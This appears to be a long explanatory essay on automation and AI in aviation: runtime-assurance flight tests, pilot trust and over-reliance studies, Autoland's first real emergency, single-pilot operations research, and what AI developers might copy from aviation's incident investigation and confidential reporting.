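A capable backup may be hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that relies on checks during operation instead of advance proof that the backup is safe. In a case study with groups of F-16s, neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions. Engineers can therefore use a more capable backup, but the checks still need an accurate model of the aircraft.

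### A filter that shares control

A sudden switch to a backup can be disruptive, so engineers later used the X-62A to test a system called Guardrails that takes control gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it combines the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

The system predicts how close the aircraft would come to a limit if the backup took over now. If that margin is *h*, the backup's share of control is λ = e^(−βh), where β sets how quickly the share falls as the margin grows. With an illustrative β of 0.01 per foot, the backup would have 5% of the control at a margin of 300 feet, half at about 70 feet and all of it at zero.

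A human pilot flew the tests in September 2024 and tried to break the limits, which included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a maximum of 4 g and a boundary on the map. Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the boundary, but the measured load factor sometimes exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. The filter limited only the commanded load factor, and the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model.

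When the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between him and the filter. A stronger filter would reduce this motion but would also give the pilot less control. The filter's safety proof uses a model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. These flights did not test the filter with an AI at the controls. Singletary also runs a company that develops such safety systems, although the tests took place with the Air Force's Test Pilot School.

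### Measuring pilots' trust

ACE's planners wanted the AI to handle the dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle. Checking the AI constantly takes attention from that job, but a pilot who never checks may miss a failure.

To measure trust in the AI, researchers put Air Force test pilots in two-seat L-29 jets at the University of Iowa and used sensors to record their physiological responses. In the early flights, which DARPA described in 2021, a safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's commands, so the AI seemed to be flying to the pilot in the back. Researchers compared the time the pilot in the back spent looking outside with the time spent on a battle-management task. In January 2023 the Test Pilot School held a simulator event to assess how closely pilots and agents were aligned, and planned further trust flights in the X-62A.

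DARPA's 2023 announcement omits the number of pilots, the findings and whether there was a comparison group. It describes a method but gives no evidence that trust increased. The measurements are also hard to interpret. A hard turn can raise a pilot's heart rate, and looking outside may be sensible monitoring. Moray's objection to the complacency studies applies here. Researchers also need to know how reliable the agent is before they can say whether a pilot trusts it too much.

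Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, offer a more open comparison, though one less related to combat. They reviewed more than 200 hours of flight tests from 2021 to 2023 and used three existing models of trust to explain how trust changed over time. Because it is a case study and several of the researchers worked for the company Ribbit, it can help others decide what to measure in air combat but can't show how far fighter pilots trust an AI.

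### Gripen, Rafale and uncrewed aircraft

According to DARPA's *ACE* page, the X-62A's autonomous combat tests continued in 2024. The Air Force planned to adapt more F-16s as AI test aircraft under the VENOM programme. DARPA's AI Reinforcements programme was to study several agents working together with incomplete information, a harder problem than the one posed in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

In Sweden, the manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew a learned agent called Centaur on a Gripen E fighter between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Unlike ACE's dogfights, these flights simulated combat beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors and long-range missiles. Saab says Centaur flew complex manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire, and that on the third flight its opponent was a real Gripen D. Sweden's defence procurement agency commissioned the work, but these details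 are the companies' claims, which do not include an error rate or a comparison with human pilots.

The French manufacturer Dassault plans an uncrewed combat aircraft to fly with a future version of its Rafale in the 2030s. In January 2026 it announced a partnership with the start-up Harmattan AI to develop AI for both aircraft. The agreement is not evidence of how well the AI flies.

The US Air Force wants uncrewed aircraft to accompany its crewed fighters. Its first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, flew in August and October 2025. Anduril says its aircraft flew semi-autonomously from the first flight, with an operator watching. However, autonomous flight does not require machine learning.

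In December 2025, Boeing's uncrewed MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with a missile in a test in Australia. According to Boeing, a crewed Super Hornet tracked the target and shared the data, and permission to fire came from a crewed E-7A command aircraft. The test is therefore evidence that these aircraft can work together, but not that a learned agent can choose its own targets.

In the Gripen tests too, the decision to fire stayed with a person. A 2023 U.S. Defense Department directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. After a single flight in the X-62A in May 2024, with no live weapons involved, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall, a supporter of the technology, told the Associated Press that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons.

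Leaving the final decision to a person is a useful safeguard only if that person can check the machine's recommendation. When an AI recommends firing at an aircraft beyond visual range, the pilot may have only the same sensor data as the AI and a few seconds to decide. In Mosier and Skitka's test, the pilots acted on a false engine-fire warning even though they could check the engine instruments, which showed normal readings.

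## AI advisers, automatic landing and smaller crews, 2020 to 2026

Airline pilots choosing an emergency airport have more time than a fighter pilot deciding whether to fire, but they also need to know how far to rely on a machine's advice. Since 2020, developers have worked on systems that advise the pilots, take over in an emergency, or replace one of the two pilots for part of the flight.

### An airport recommendation with a missing fact

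Many airlines teach their pilots to make decisions with a checklist called FOR-DEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. When a flight can't reach its destination, much of the work is gathering the facts, because weather, runway and fuel information comes from separate sources.

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (*Beyond Recommendations*, 2024) tested tools to help pilots choose an airport to divert to, using 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. Each pilot sat alone in an A320 simulator with a tablet that listed nearby airports, their runways and weather, the flying time to each and the fuel left on arrival. Eight pilots had only this list. The others had one of three versions with added support from a hand-tuned scoring formula, not machine learning.

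In one of the three scenarios, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, which had good weather and ground connections, but did not account for the many other flights that would also divert there and fill the airport. The researchers had told the pilots that the system used only the information in its table, and they counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

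| Version | What the tablet added to the list | Over-reliant pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Up to three recommended airports once an emergency began | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Yellow and red highlights on possible problems, from normal flight onwards, with no recommendation | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Highlights in normal flight, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

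Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system should help pilots reason towards their own decision. Their results are consistent with that conclusion but can't establish it. Only the recommendations group differed significantly from the baseline group, and that difference would not remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The gap between six pilots and four could easily be due to chance.

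The pilots' comments show how the highlights could mislead people even without a recommendation. Berlin was a better choice than Hanover, but its runway was slightly wet, and the system marked this in red. Pilots who had the plain list mentioned the wet runway briefly or not at all. Several who saw the red marking found it hard to ignore, although they knew the runway was fine.

Pilots can also agree with a machine for reasons other than automation bias. In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, and the system's advice favoured Casablanca. Thirty-one of the 32 pilots chose it, including seven of the eight who received no advice, because it was about ten minutes closer than the alternative.

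After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three versions of the support decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than the baseline group. Pilots given only recommendations decided no faster than those with continuous support, apparently because they had to check a suggestion they had not expected. In the Hamburg scenario, which had no time pressure, decisions took about equally long across the versions.

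When the researchers asked what had helped most, 30 of the 32 pilots named the quick overview of information, which even the baseline version gave them. Some suggested that the system withhold its recommendation until the pilot had made a choice. One compared this to a captain who asks for the first officer's opinion before giving his own, so that the first officer does not simply agree.

### Assistants and language models

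The European research project HAIKU has built prototypes of more active assistants. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes three of them:

- One helps a pilot who is flying alone and has been startled by a sudden event, which can disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. It directs the pilot to the instruments that matter.
- One helps a crew to choose a new destination and lets them negotiate over the options. It considers passengers' connections as well as fuel and runway length.
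- One does repetitive tasks for a controller who runs an airport tower remotely. It can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them.

Pilots and controllers have used the prototypes in simulations, but the article's main result is a list of 165 design requirements. The three design teams found the list useful, but that doesn't show that the assistants improve decisions. The startle assistant seems the hardest to design well, because it gives advice when the pilot is least able to question it.

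Air traffic control supervisors now decide when to split or merge sectors of airspace without an integrated decision aid. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) propose an AI system that would predict when a change is needed, but they have not tested it. An earlier experiment by Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016) suggests that controllers may resist a tool even when its advice is sound. They gave 16 controllers advice on resolving conflicts between aircraft, without telling them that it replayed either their own earlier solution or a colleague's different one. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster, but still rejected some of them.

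In September 2026 EASA held a contest for AI systems at a conference in Cologne. FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit prototype from the company Kairós Aeroespacial, was one of the ten finalists. According to Ryan, the company says the prototype organises information, compares options, points out uncertainty and lets the crew trace its reasoning, while "the pilot remains the decision-maker". The conference audience chose the winners by vote, which did not test these claims.

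Research on language models in the cockpit is at an earlier stage. In 2025 Marc Schlichting and colleagues at Stanford connected a language model to a flight simulator in a system called LeRAAT, which reads live flight data, looks up passages in aircraft manuals and writes advice for the pilot. They demonstrated the system but did not run a controlled comparison of pilots with and without it. In air traffic control, Justas Andriuškevičius and Junzi Sun reported in 2024 that their best language-model agent resolved 119 of 120 simulated conflicts. No controller took part, so the experiment did not test the agent's value as an adviser.

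The European Union's AI Act regulates systems mainly by their use and contains no general ban on language models in safety-critical systems. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* overstates the law when it states that the Act currently rules them out because they can invent facts. Invented facts are still a serious problem. A wrong runway length in a fluent answer looks just like a right one, and a pilot who has to look up every figure saves no time.

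### How Autoland takes over

Garmin's Autoland makes the diversion decision itself and then flies the aircraft to the airport. Garmin introduced it in 2019 for small aircraft, which often carry only one pilot. It is certified conventional automation and works as follows:

1. The pilot or a passenger presses a red button. The system can also activate itself if it detects a loss of cabin pressure or determines that the pilot is incapacitated.
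2. It selects an airport by set criteria, such as distance, fuel, weather and runway length.
3. It flies there, sends the emergency transponder code and announces its plans over the radio in a synthetic voice.
4. It lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine or engines.

A pilot who is able to fly can switch Garmin Autoland off at any time. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* lists the first three aircraft for which the FAA approved it, all in 2020: the Piper M600, the Cirrus SF50 and the Daher TBM 940. More than 1,700 aircraft now have it.

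In August 2026 Embraer announced that Brazilian, American and European authorities had certified its Phenom 300EV jet with Autoland. Dagouret (2026), in *Embraer Phenom 300EV certifié avec le système Garmin Emergency Autoland*, repeats the company's claim that this is the first light jet with the system, though the Cirrus SF50, a smaller jet, also has it. Embraer had to develop a new electronic controller for the brakes and steering so that Autoland could stop the aircraft on the runway without a pilot pressing the brake pedals.

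### The landing of 20 December 2025

Autoland's first real emergency began when a King Air B200 suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after takeoff from Aspen, Colorado. The two pilots, who had no passengers aboard, put on their oxygen masks. When the cabin air became too thin, Autoland engaged automatically. It selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes.

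The pilots were conscious the whole time. Chris Townsley, who heads the company that operated the aircraft, said they decided to leave the system on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They monitored it and were ready to take over. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* mentions some initial confusion. The aircraft landed safely, and Jalopnik's *Autoland Emergency System Sees First Practical Use As Plane Loses Pressurization* (2025) reports that the pilots were unharmed.

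Garmin called this the first use of Autoland from start to finish in an actual emergency. One success shows, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least 5%, so the case for the system still depends on its certification tests.

However, the system's radio message gave a false reason for the emergency, and people listening on the ground believed that the pilots were incapacitated. Because the pilots were conscious, a message reporting only the loss of pressure would have been more useful to controllers. Townsley also described the system as all-or-nothing, so the crew could keep using it only by leaving it in full control.

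### One pilot awake in the cruise

Autoland can land a small aircraft when its only pilot collapses and the alternative may be a passenger who has never landed a plane. Automation that replaces a trained second pilot on an airliner has to meet a much higher standard.

Manufacturers asked EASA to consider two ways of flying large airliners with fewer pilots at the controls. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots are on board, but one rests during part of the cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the whole trip. Extended minimum-crew operations could reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights, where airlines now add a third or fourth so that the crew can take turns resting.

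Dutch and German aerospace research centres studied both ideas for EASA, using interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. They asked whether a flight with a smaller crew could be as safe as one with two pilots at the controls. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concentrates on the version in which one pilot rests while the other is alone for up to 150 minutes, including the time the resting pilot needs to wake up and be briefed.

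One pilot may already be alone at the controls for short periods, while the other takes a toilet break or naps in the seat, which European rules allow for up to 45 minutes. The new arrangement would make these periods much longer and have the other pilot sleep outside the cockpit.

Two pilots notice when something is wrong with each other. In an old simulator study, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation, and a minute and a half on average. EASA's *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (2024) treats pilot incapacitation as one of the main hazards to address. Cameras can measure drooping eyelids, but the researchers found no single instrument that detects every kind of impairment, and they doubted that pilots would accept sensors on their bodies. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they would take seven and a half minutes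 on average to find a pilot who collapsed at a random moment, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

People think less clearly just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia that can last up to 35 minutes according to earlier research. An experiment in an A320 simulator found that it had no effect on how crews handled an engine fire, but the experiment had few participants, and the resting pilot was already up and in the cockpit when the fire began. A loss of cabin pressure would be much harder to handle. At 35,000 feet a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and in that time the resting pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

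**Workload and fatigue.** A pilot alone at the controls has to fly, navigate and talk on the radio, and if something goes wrong, must also brief a sleepy colleague. Long quiet periods are also a problem. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilot must also stay strapped in, although the average gap between toilet breaks is only a little over two hours.

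Pilots normally catch each other's mistakes by cross-checking. Software might check some predictable tasks, but the researchers had found no technology or procedure that could replace the other pilot's check on the remaining tasks.

### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

In the second experiment, in September 2024, nine crews each made two flights in an Airbus A350 simulator (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*). A passenger became seriously ill on one flight, and there were two hydraulic failures on the other. The captain was always the one resting. When called, the captain returned within about two minutes but was supposed to wait until 15 minutes after the call before acting or helping to decide.

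In eight of the 18 flights, the first officer chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain. Four of those choices changed once both pilots were working together. Other first officers waited, and one of them continued towards Iceland, further from the airports in Britain, despite a warning to land as soon as possible.

Most captains ignored the 15-minute rule and started helping early. They said a fixed wait felt artificial, particularly for the person legally responsible for the flight. Three first officers rated their mental workload at 8 or more out of 10 during the hydraulic failures. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot just after the first failure and noticed because a second warning sounded. The captains had not actually slept, so the experiment probably made their return easier than it would be in service.

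The experiment involved nine crews, so its figures can't establish an error rate, and the researchers did not intend them to. It also had no matching flights with both pilots present, so some of the mistakes might have happened anyway. But it did expose a conflict in the procedure, because a pilot alone must either make a decision that belongs to the captain or lose time that the aircraft may not have.

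Several pilots asked for a system that would suggest airports and act as a second opinion. The recommendation tool that misled six of eight pilots about Hanover was similar, and those pilots were also alone. Such a tool might still be better than nothing, but a crew that used it to replace a colleague would need it to account for airports that are full.

### A pause, and who welcomed it

The final report concludes that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". It does not conclude that smaller crews are unsafe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they were developing, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would detect a collapsed pilot or check a decision. Because aviation rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants the change, the researchers could hardly have reached a different conclusion without those details.

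AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, that means "smart cockpit" systems and rigorous tests of how they manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, respond to security threats and provide automatic backups.

Pilot unions had opposed the idea from the start. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) had argued that its purpose was to stretch the legal limits on pilots' working hours. The researchers' economic analysis gives this some support, since they expected no financial benefit unless those limits changed. Pilots in the A350 study also saw a safety problem in extending the limits. If a flight could legally reach its destination only because of the rest periods, a first officer might hesitate to wake a colleague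 early, since doing so could mean abandoning the trip.

FLYER reports that the association considered the plan stalled for now. In a statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots called the study "a clear validation" of their concerns, but also "not a final verdict". Unions have an interest in keeping pilots' jobs, and manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft that need fewer pilots, which is a reason to check both sides' arguments. The simulator results support the unions' point about cross-checking.

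Manufacturers have said less in public. According to the final report, they argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that new systems and training could make up for the absent pilot. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) says Airbus was expected to continue its research. It also links the pause to union opposition, although the final report's reasons are about safety.

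### What aviation professionals say they would accept

In EASA's 2024–2025 survey on the ethics of AI, 231 aviation professionals judged eight imagined uses. Their ratings for acceptance, trust and comfort averaged 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint. Two-thirds rejected at least one use.

The second figure is weaker evidence of opposition than it sounds. Respondents were asked about eight uses, so two-thirds of them would reject at least one even if each person had only an independent 13% chance of rejecting any given use. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may not represent the industry, and they were judging descriptions rather than systems they had worked with.

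*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) relies on the opinions of only three experts, who went through a standard 48-question survey of safety culture and predicted how AI assistants might change the answers. They foresaw both harm and benefits. Their predictions can help an airline decide what to watch for, but to measure the effect, the airline would have to give its staff the same survey before and after introducing an assistant.

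## What AI developers have been advised to copy from aviation

American airlines have become so safe that people worried about AI have asked whether AI developers could copy the way aviation learns from failure. They mostly have in mind independent accident investigation, confidential reporting and the sharing of safety data between competitors. These institutions were in place long before anyone tried to certify machine learning, and they mostly deal with failures involving people and conventional automation.

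### Investigators who don't write the rules

In the United States, the NTSB investigates civil aviation accidents. It can find fault with the FAA, which writes the rules and runs air traffic control, because the two agencies are separate. After the collision over the Potomac in January 2025, the NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA, according to its report *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

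Investigators collect wreckage, recordings, radar data, medical records and interviews, and much of their work is ruling out possible causes. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) lists 15 findings about factors that did not cause the accident, such as fatigue, weather and mechanical faults. One finding is that the control tower was below its target staffing that night but had enough people on duty for a second controller to handle the helicopters. The supervisor had kept that job combined with another, so hiring more controllers would not by itself have solved the problem. The helicopter's recorder also showed that its crew never heard the word "circling", which would have told them that the jet was going to turn towards a different runway.

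US law stops the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio, although the agency can publish relevant transcripts. The law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. These protections make it easier for companies and crews to cooperate, but do not give them immunity.

Evidence that investigations save lives comes mainly from cases in which a finding led to a change, such as the international rule after Überlingen that pilots must follow a collision advisory. There is no similar aviation system without investigators to compare against. The NTSB also can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations.

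### The reports that go to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport in Virginia hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

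The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and had received no reports after six months, according to AOPA. The pilots' union told the FAA that it could not be the one to receive them, since it was also the agency that punished pilots. NASA had no such power, and in April 1976 it opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

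1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an incident or a hazard.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If the hazard needs attention, they alert an organisation that can fix it, without naming the reporter.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter for more detail.
4. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing. It removes other identifying details and destroys the original.
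5. Reports that analysts have studied in detail go into a public database.

The proof of filing can save a pilot from a penalty. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days and the FAA has found no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names included. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

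ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now usually receives more than 10,000. The number depends on how many people fly and how willing they are to report, so the increase does not mean that flying has become that much more dangerous. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify the reports. They are good for finding hazards but a poor measure of how common those hazards are.

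Some of the resulting fixes are small. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. ASRS also contributed to larger changes, including crew resource management and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule against unnecessary conversation during critical stages of flight. NASA calls the number of accidents ASRS has prevented "unknowable".

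### Data from uneventful flights

People can report only what they notice, so airlines also analyse flight recorder data from ordinary flights. In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, Higgins (2025), an aviation professor at the University of North Dakota, explains that analysts can see when approaches to a runway are becoming too fast or badly aligned before an accident happens there.

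Since about 2007, an FAA programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) has combined such data with voluntary reports from many airlines. By 2018, its participants accounted for 99% of US airline operations. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes one result. Pilots were reporting terrain warnings that seemed wrong or overcautious, and some had begun to take the warnings less seriously. Analysts identified the conditions that triggered the unnecessary alerts, the industry adopted two remedies, and reports of such alerts fell.

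The remedies came from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which the FAA and the industry formed in 1997. A White House commission had just set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years (Matthews, 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). CAST's members agreed not to compete on safety. They use the shared data to choose safety measures, which airlines adopt voluntarily.

The FAA reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* attributes the fall to CAST's measures, while the FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other work. The FAA's account is more plausible because so much else changed in those years. The commission also set its goal in response to a crisis, and if the starting figure reflects an unusually bad period, the rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. CAST plausibly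 caused part of the improvement, but the size of its contribution is unknown.

This kind of sharing protects companies as well as individuals. CAST now belongs to a wider U.S. Aviation Safety Team, and the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team* (2025) would keep the information that members volunteer confidential indefinitely. It makes exceptions for matters such as crime, falsification and reckless conduct, and the FAA could release summaries without names. The FAA argues that companies would otherwise stop contributing. But the order would also keep secret whether a particular airline had adopted a recommended safety measure, which passengers might reasonably want to know.

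Having the data is also not enough if nobody acts on it. Between October 2021 and December 2024, there were 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near Washington's Reagan National Airport, or about 13 a day. According to FlightGlobal, Homendy told reporters that the figures came from a voluntary reporting system the FAA "could have used any time". Local controllers had also raised concerns, but the FAA did not act on them. The Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from its helicopters near major airports, so it did not notice how often they flew too high. The pattern became public only after the collision, when an investigator from outside both organisations disclosed it.

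### Hunt's search for a race to the bottom

Some people fear that companies or countries competing over AI will cut back on safety to get ahead, a pattern known as a race to the bottom. In 2020 Will Hunt of the University of California, Berkeley, looked for signs of this in aviation, drawing on interviews with people in the industry and a review of its use of automation. Gupta (2020) summarises Hunt's report, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, under the same title.

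Hunt found little evidence that competition was undermining safety, and some signs that it was modestly raising safety standards. Companies were using AI to predict maintenance needs, plan routes and support decisions, but not to take full control of a flight. He tentatively found that military avionics was even more cautious than civil, though DARPA's AI has since flown mock dogfights in the X-62A.

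He first points to regulation. Certification takes so long that a company gains little by rushing a product, and companies hesitate to deploy AI commercially until they know what standards it must meet. A crash can also bring a manufacturer fines, lost orders and a damaged reputation, as had just happened to Boeing with the 737 MAX. And because a crash makes passengers nervous about flying in general, each company has an interest in its rivals' safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected and Airbus withdrew it.

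The finding is limited because companies that had barely begun to use AI in critical systems had not yet faced much temptation to cut corners on it, and the technology was not ready in any case. People in an industry may also describe its safety culture as better than it is. The MAX supports Hunt's point about the consequences of failure, but commercial pressure still affected safety decisions about its conventional software, despite the same regulator and the same risk to the company's reputation.

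Hunt advised governments to invest more in testing and evaluating AI. He advised regulators in different countries to develop common standards and to encourage companies to share information about failures. He also favoured using AI for less critical tasks first, so that developers and regulators could learn before lives depended on the system.

### A report button for AI

The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) suggested one confidential reporting database for AI professionals and another for users and others affected by the technology. It also proposed licences for people who build or operate AI, and teamwork training modelled on crew resource management.

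Higgins proposed in 2025 that AI companies, regulators and academics form a group like CAST. Every AI product would have a button for reporting false or unsafe output to both the company and the group. The group would also pool data from the AI systems themselves and search it for early signs of danger. He thinks AI companies now work on safety separately and mostly react to mistakes, as early aviation companies did. He does not claim that his plan would be a complete solution.

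The button would probably produce far more reports than people could read. If one in 10,000 of a chatbot's 500 million users pressed it each month, it would produce 50,000 reports a month, about five times what NASA receives. Most ASRS reports come from trained people who know that something went wrong, whereas a chatbot user who believes an invented fact has no reason to report it. Software could sort the reports, but somebody would have to check what it discarded.

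A database for professionals looks more promising, but it would need a different incentive. Pilots report to NASA partly because the FAA, which can suspend their licences, promises not to do so if they report. AI engineers usually have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employers, so they need protection from dismissal or lawsuits.

Lawmakers have adopted some of this. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, and protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. These duties are closer to an airline's duty to report an accident than to ASRS, because they apply to companies and to severe events.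 A public AI Incident Database has existed since 2020, but it relies mostly on press coverage. In April 2026, NASA listed railways, healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity as the American fields that had copied ASRS, but did not list AI.

No country appears to have an independent investigator for AI in general with powers like the NTSB's. Such a body would need good records. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026) proposes that AI systems in aircraft record the information they received, the alternatives they considered and why they chose one. Recording the information received is straightforward, but a neural network may not produce an explicit list of alternatives, and an explanation it generates afterwards may not describe what caused its choice.

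### How far the comparison holds

Engineers can list and grade an aircraft system's failures because the system has a defined job. A general-purpose model can write a poem, a medical summary or a rover's route, so nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Regulators can partly solve this problem by assessing each use separately. JPL needed to show only that the route Claude had drafted was safe to drive, not that Claude was safe for every purpose. Confidential reporting is easier to apply to AI, because ASRS accepts reports of hazards that nobody predicted.

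AI models also change faster than aircraft designs. An airliner's design may stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash protects many later flights, but a company may replace a model before an investigator has finished studying it. Developers could keep old versions and record which one produced each output. Frequent updates are also a reason for more reporting, because each one can introduce new faults, as an update to the A320's elevator computers apparently did.

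Another objection is that engineers understand why a wing breaks but often can't explain why a network gave a particular answer. This matters a great deal for certification but less for learning from incidents, because ASRS mainly deals with human performance, and nobody has equations for how a tired pilot will behave either. In one respect a frozen model is easier to investigate than a pilot, since an investigator with the same software, settings and inputs can run it again. Finding a pattern of failures does not guarantee a repair, though, because retraining a model to remove one fault may create another. Fixing a model can therefore be harder than repainting a confusing airport marking.

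A difference that is harder to overcome is that harm from AI can go unnoticed, while an airliner crash is obvious. Someone refused a loan by a biased model may never learn of the bias, which may be visible only across thousands of decisions. Pooled data could help, since airlines already use it to find problems that no individual crew would notice. But aviation analysts have learned which warning signs matter from a century of crashes. Analysts studying loans would need to know what happened to comparable applicants, and companies may not collect that information or be willing to share it.

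Voluntary cooperation in aviation also depends on a regulator with power. Airlines can choose whether to adopt CAST's measures, but FAA inspectors check whether they have considered the risks CAST identified and can increase surveillance of airlines that have not. Without such a regulator, AI companies that made similar promises could drop them when they became expensive. The European and Californian laws partly address this problem by making some reporting compulsory. However, they do not impose anything like aviation's wait for certification, which according to Hunt removes much of the reward for rushing.

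Aviation's reporting systems are designed for honest mistakes. The FAA's waiver excludes deliberate violations, and criminals do not report themselves to NASA. AI developers also have to deal with people who use a working model to commit fraud or break into computers. Publishing how someone got past a model's safeguards could help attackers as well as defenders. Developers could report such cases through a restricted channel and publish them after a fix, as computer-security researchers often do with software flaws. But if the same trick works on several companies' models and nobody knows how to stop it, the companies may have to share the details among themselves and keep them from the public for a long time.
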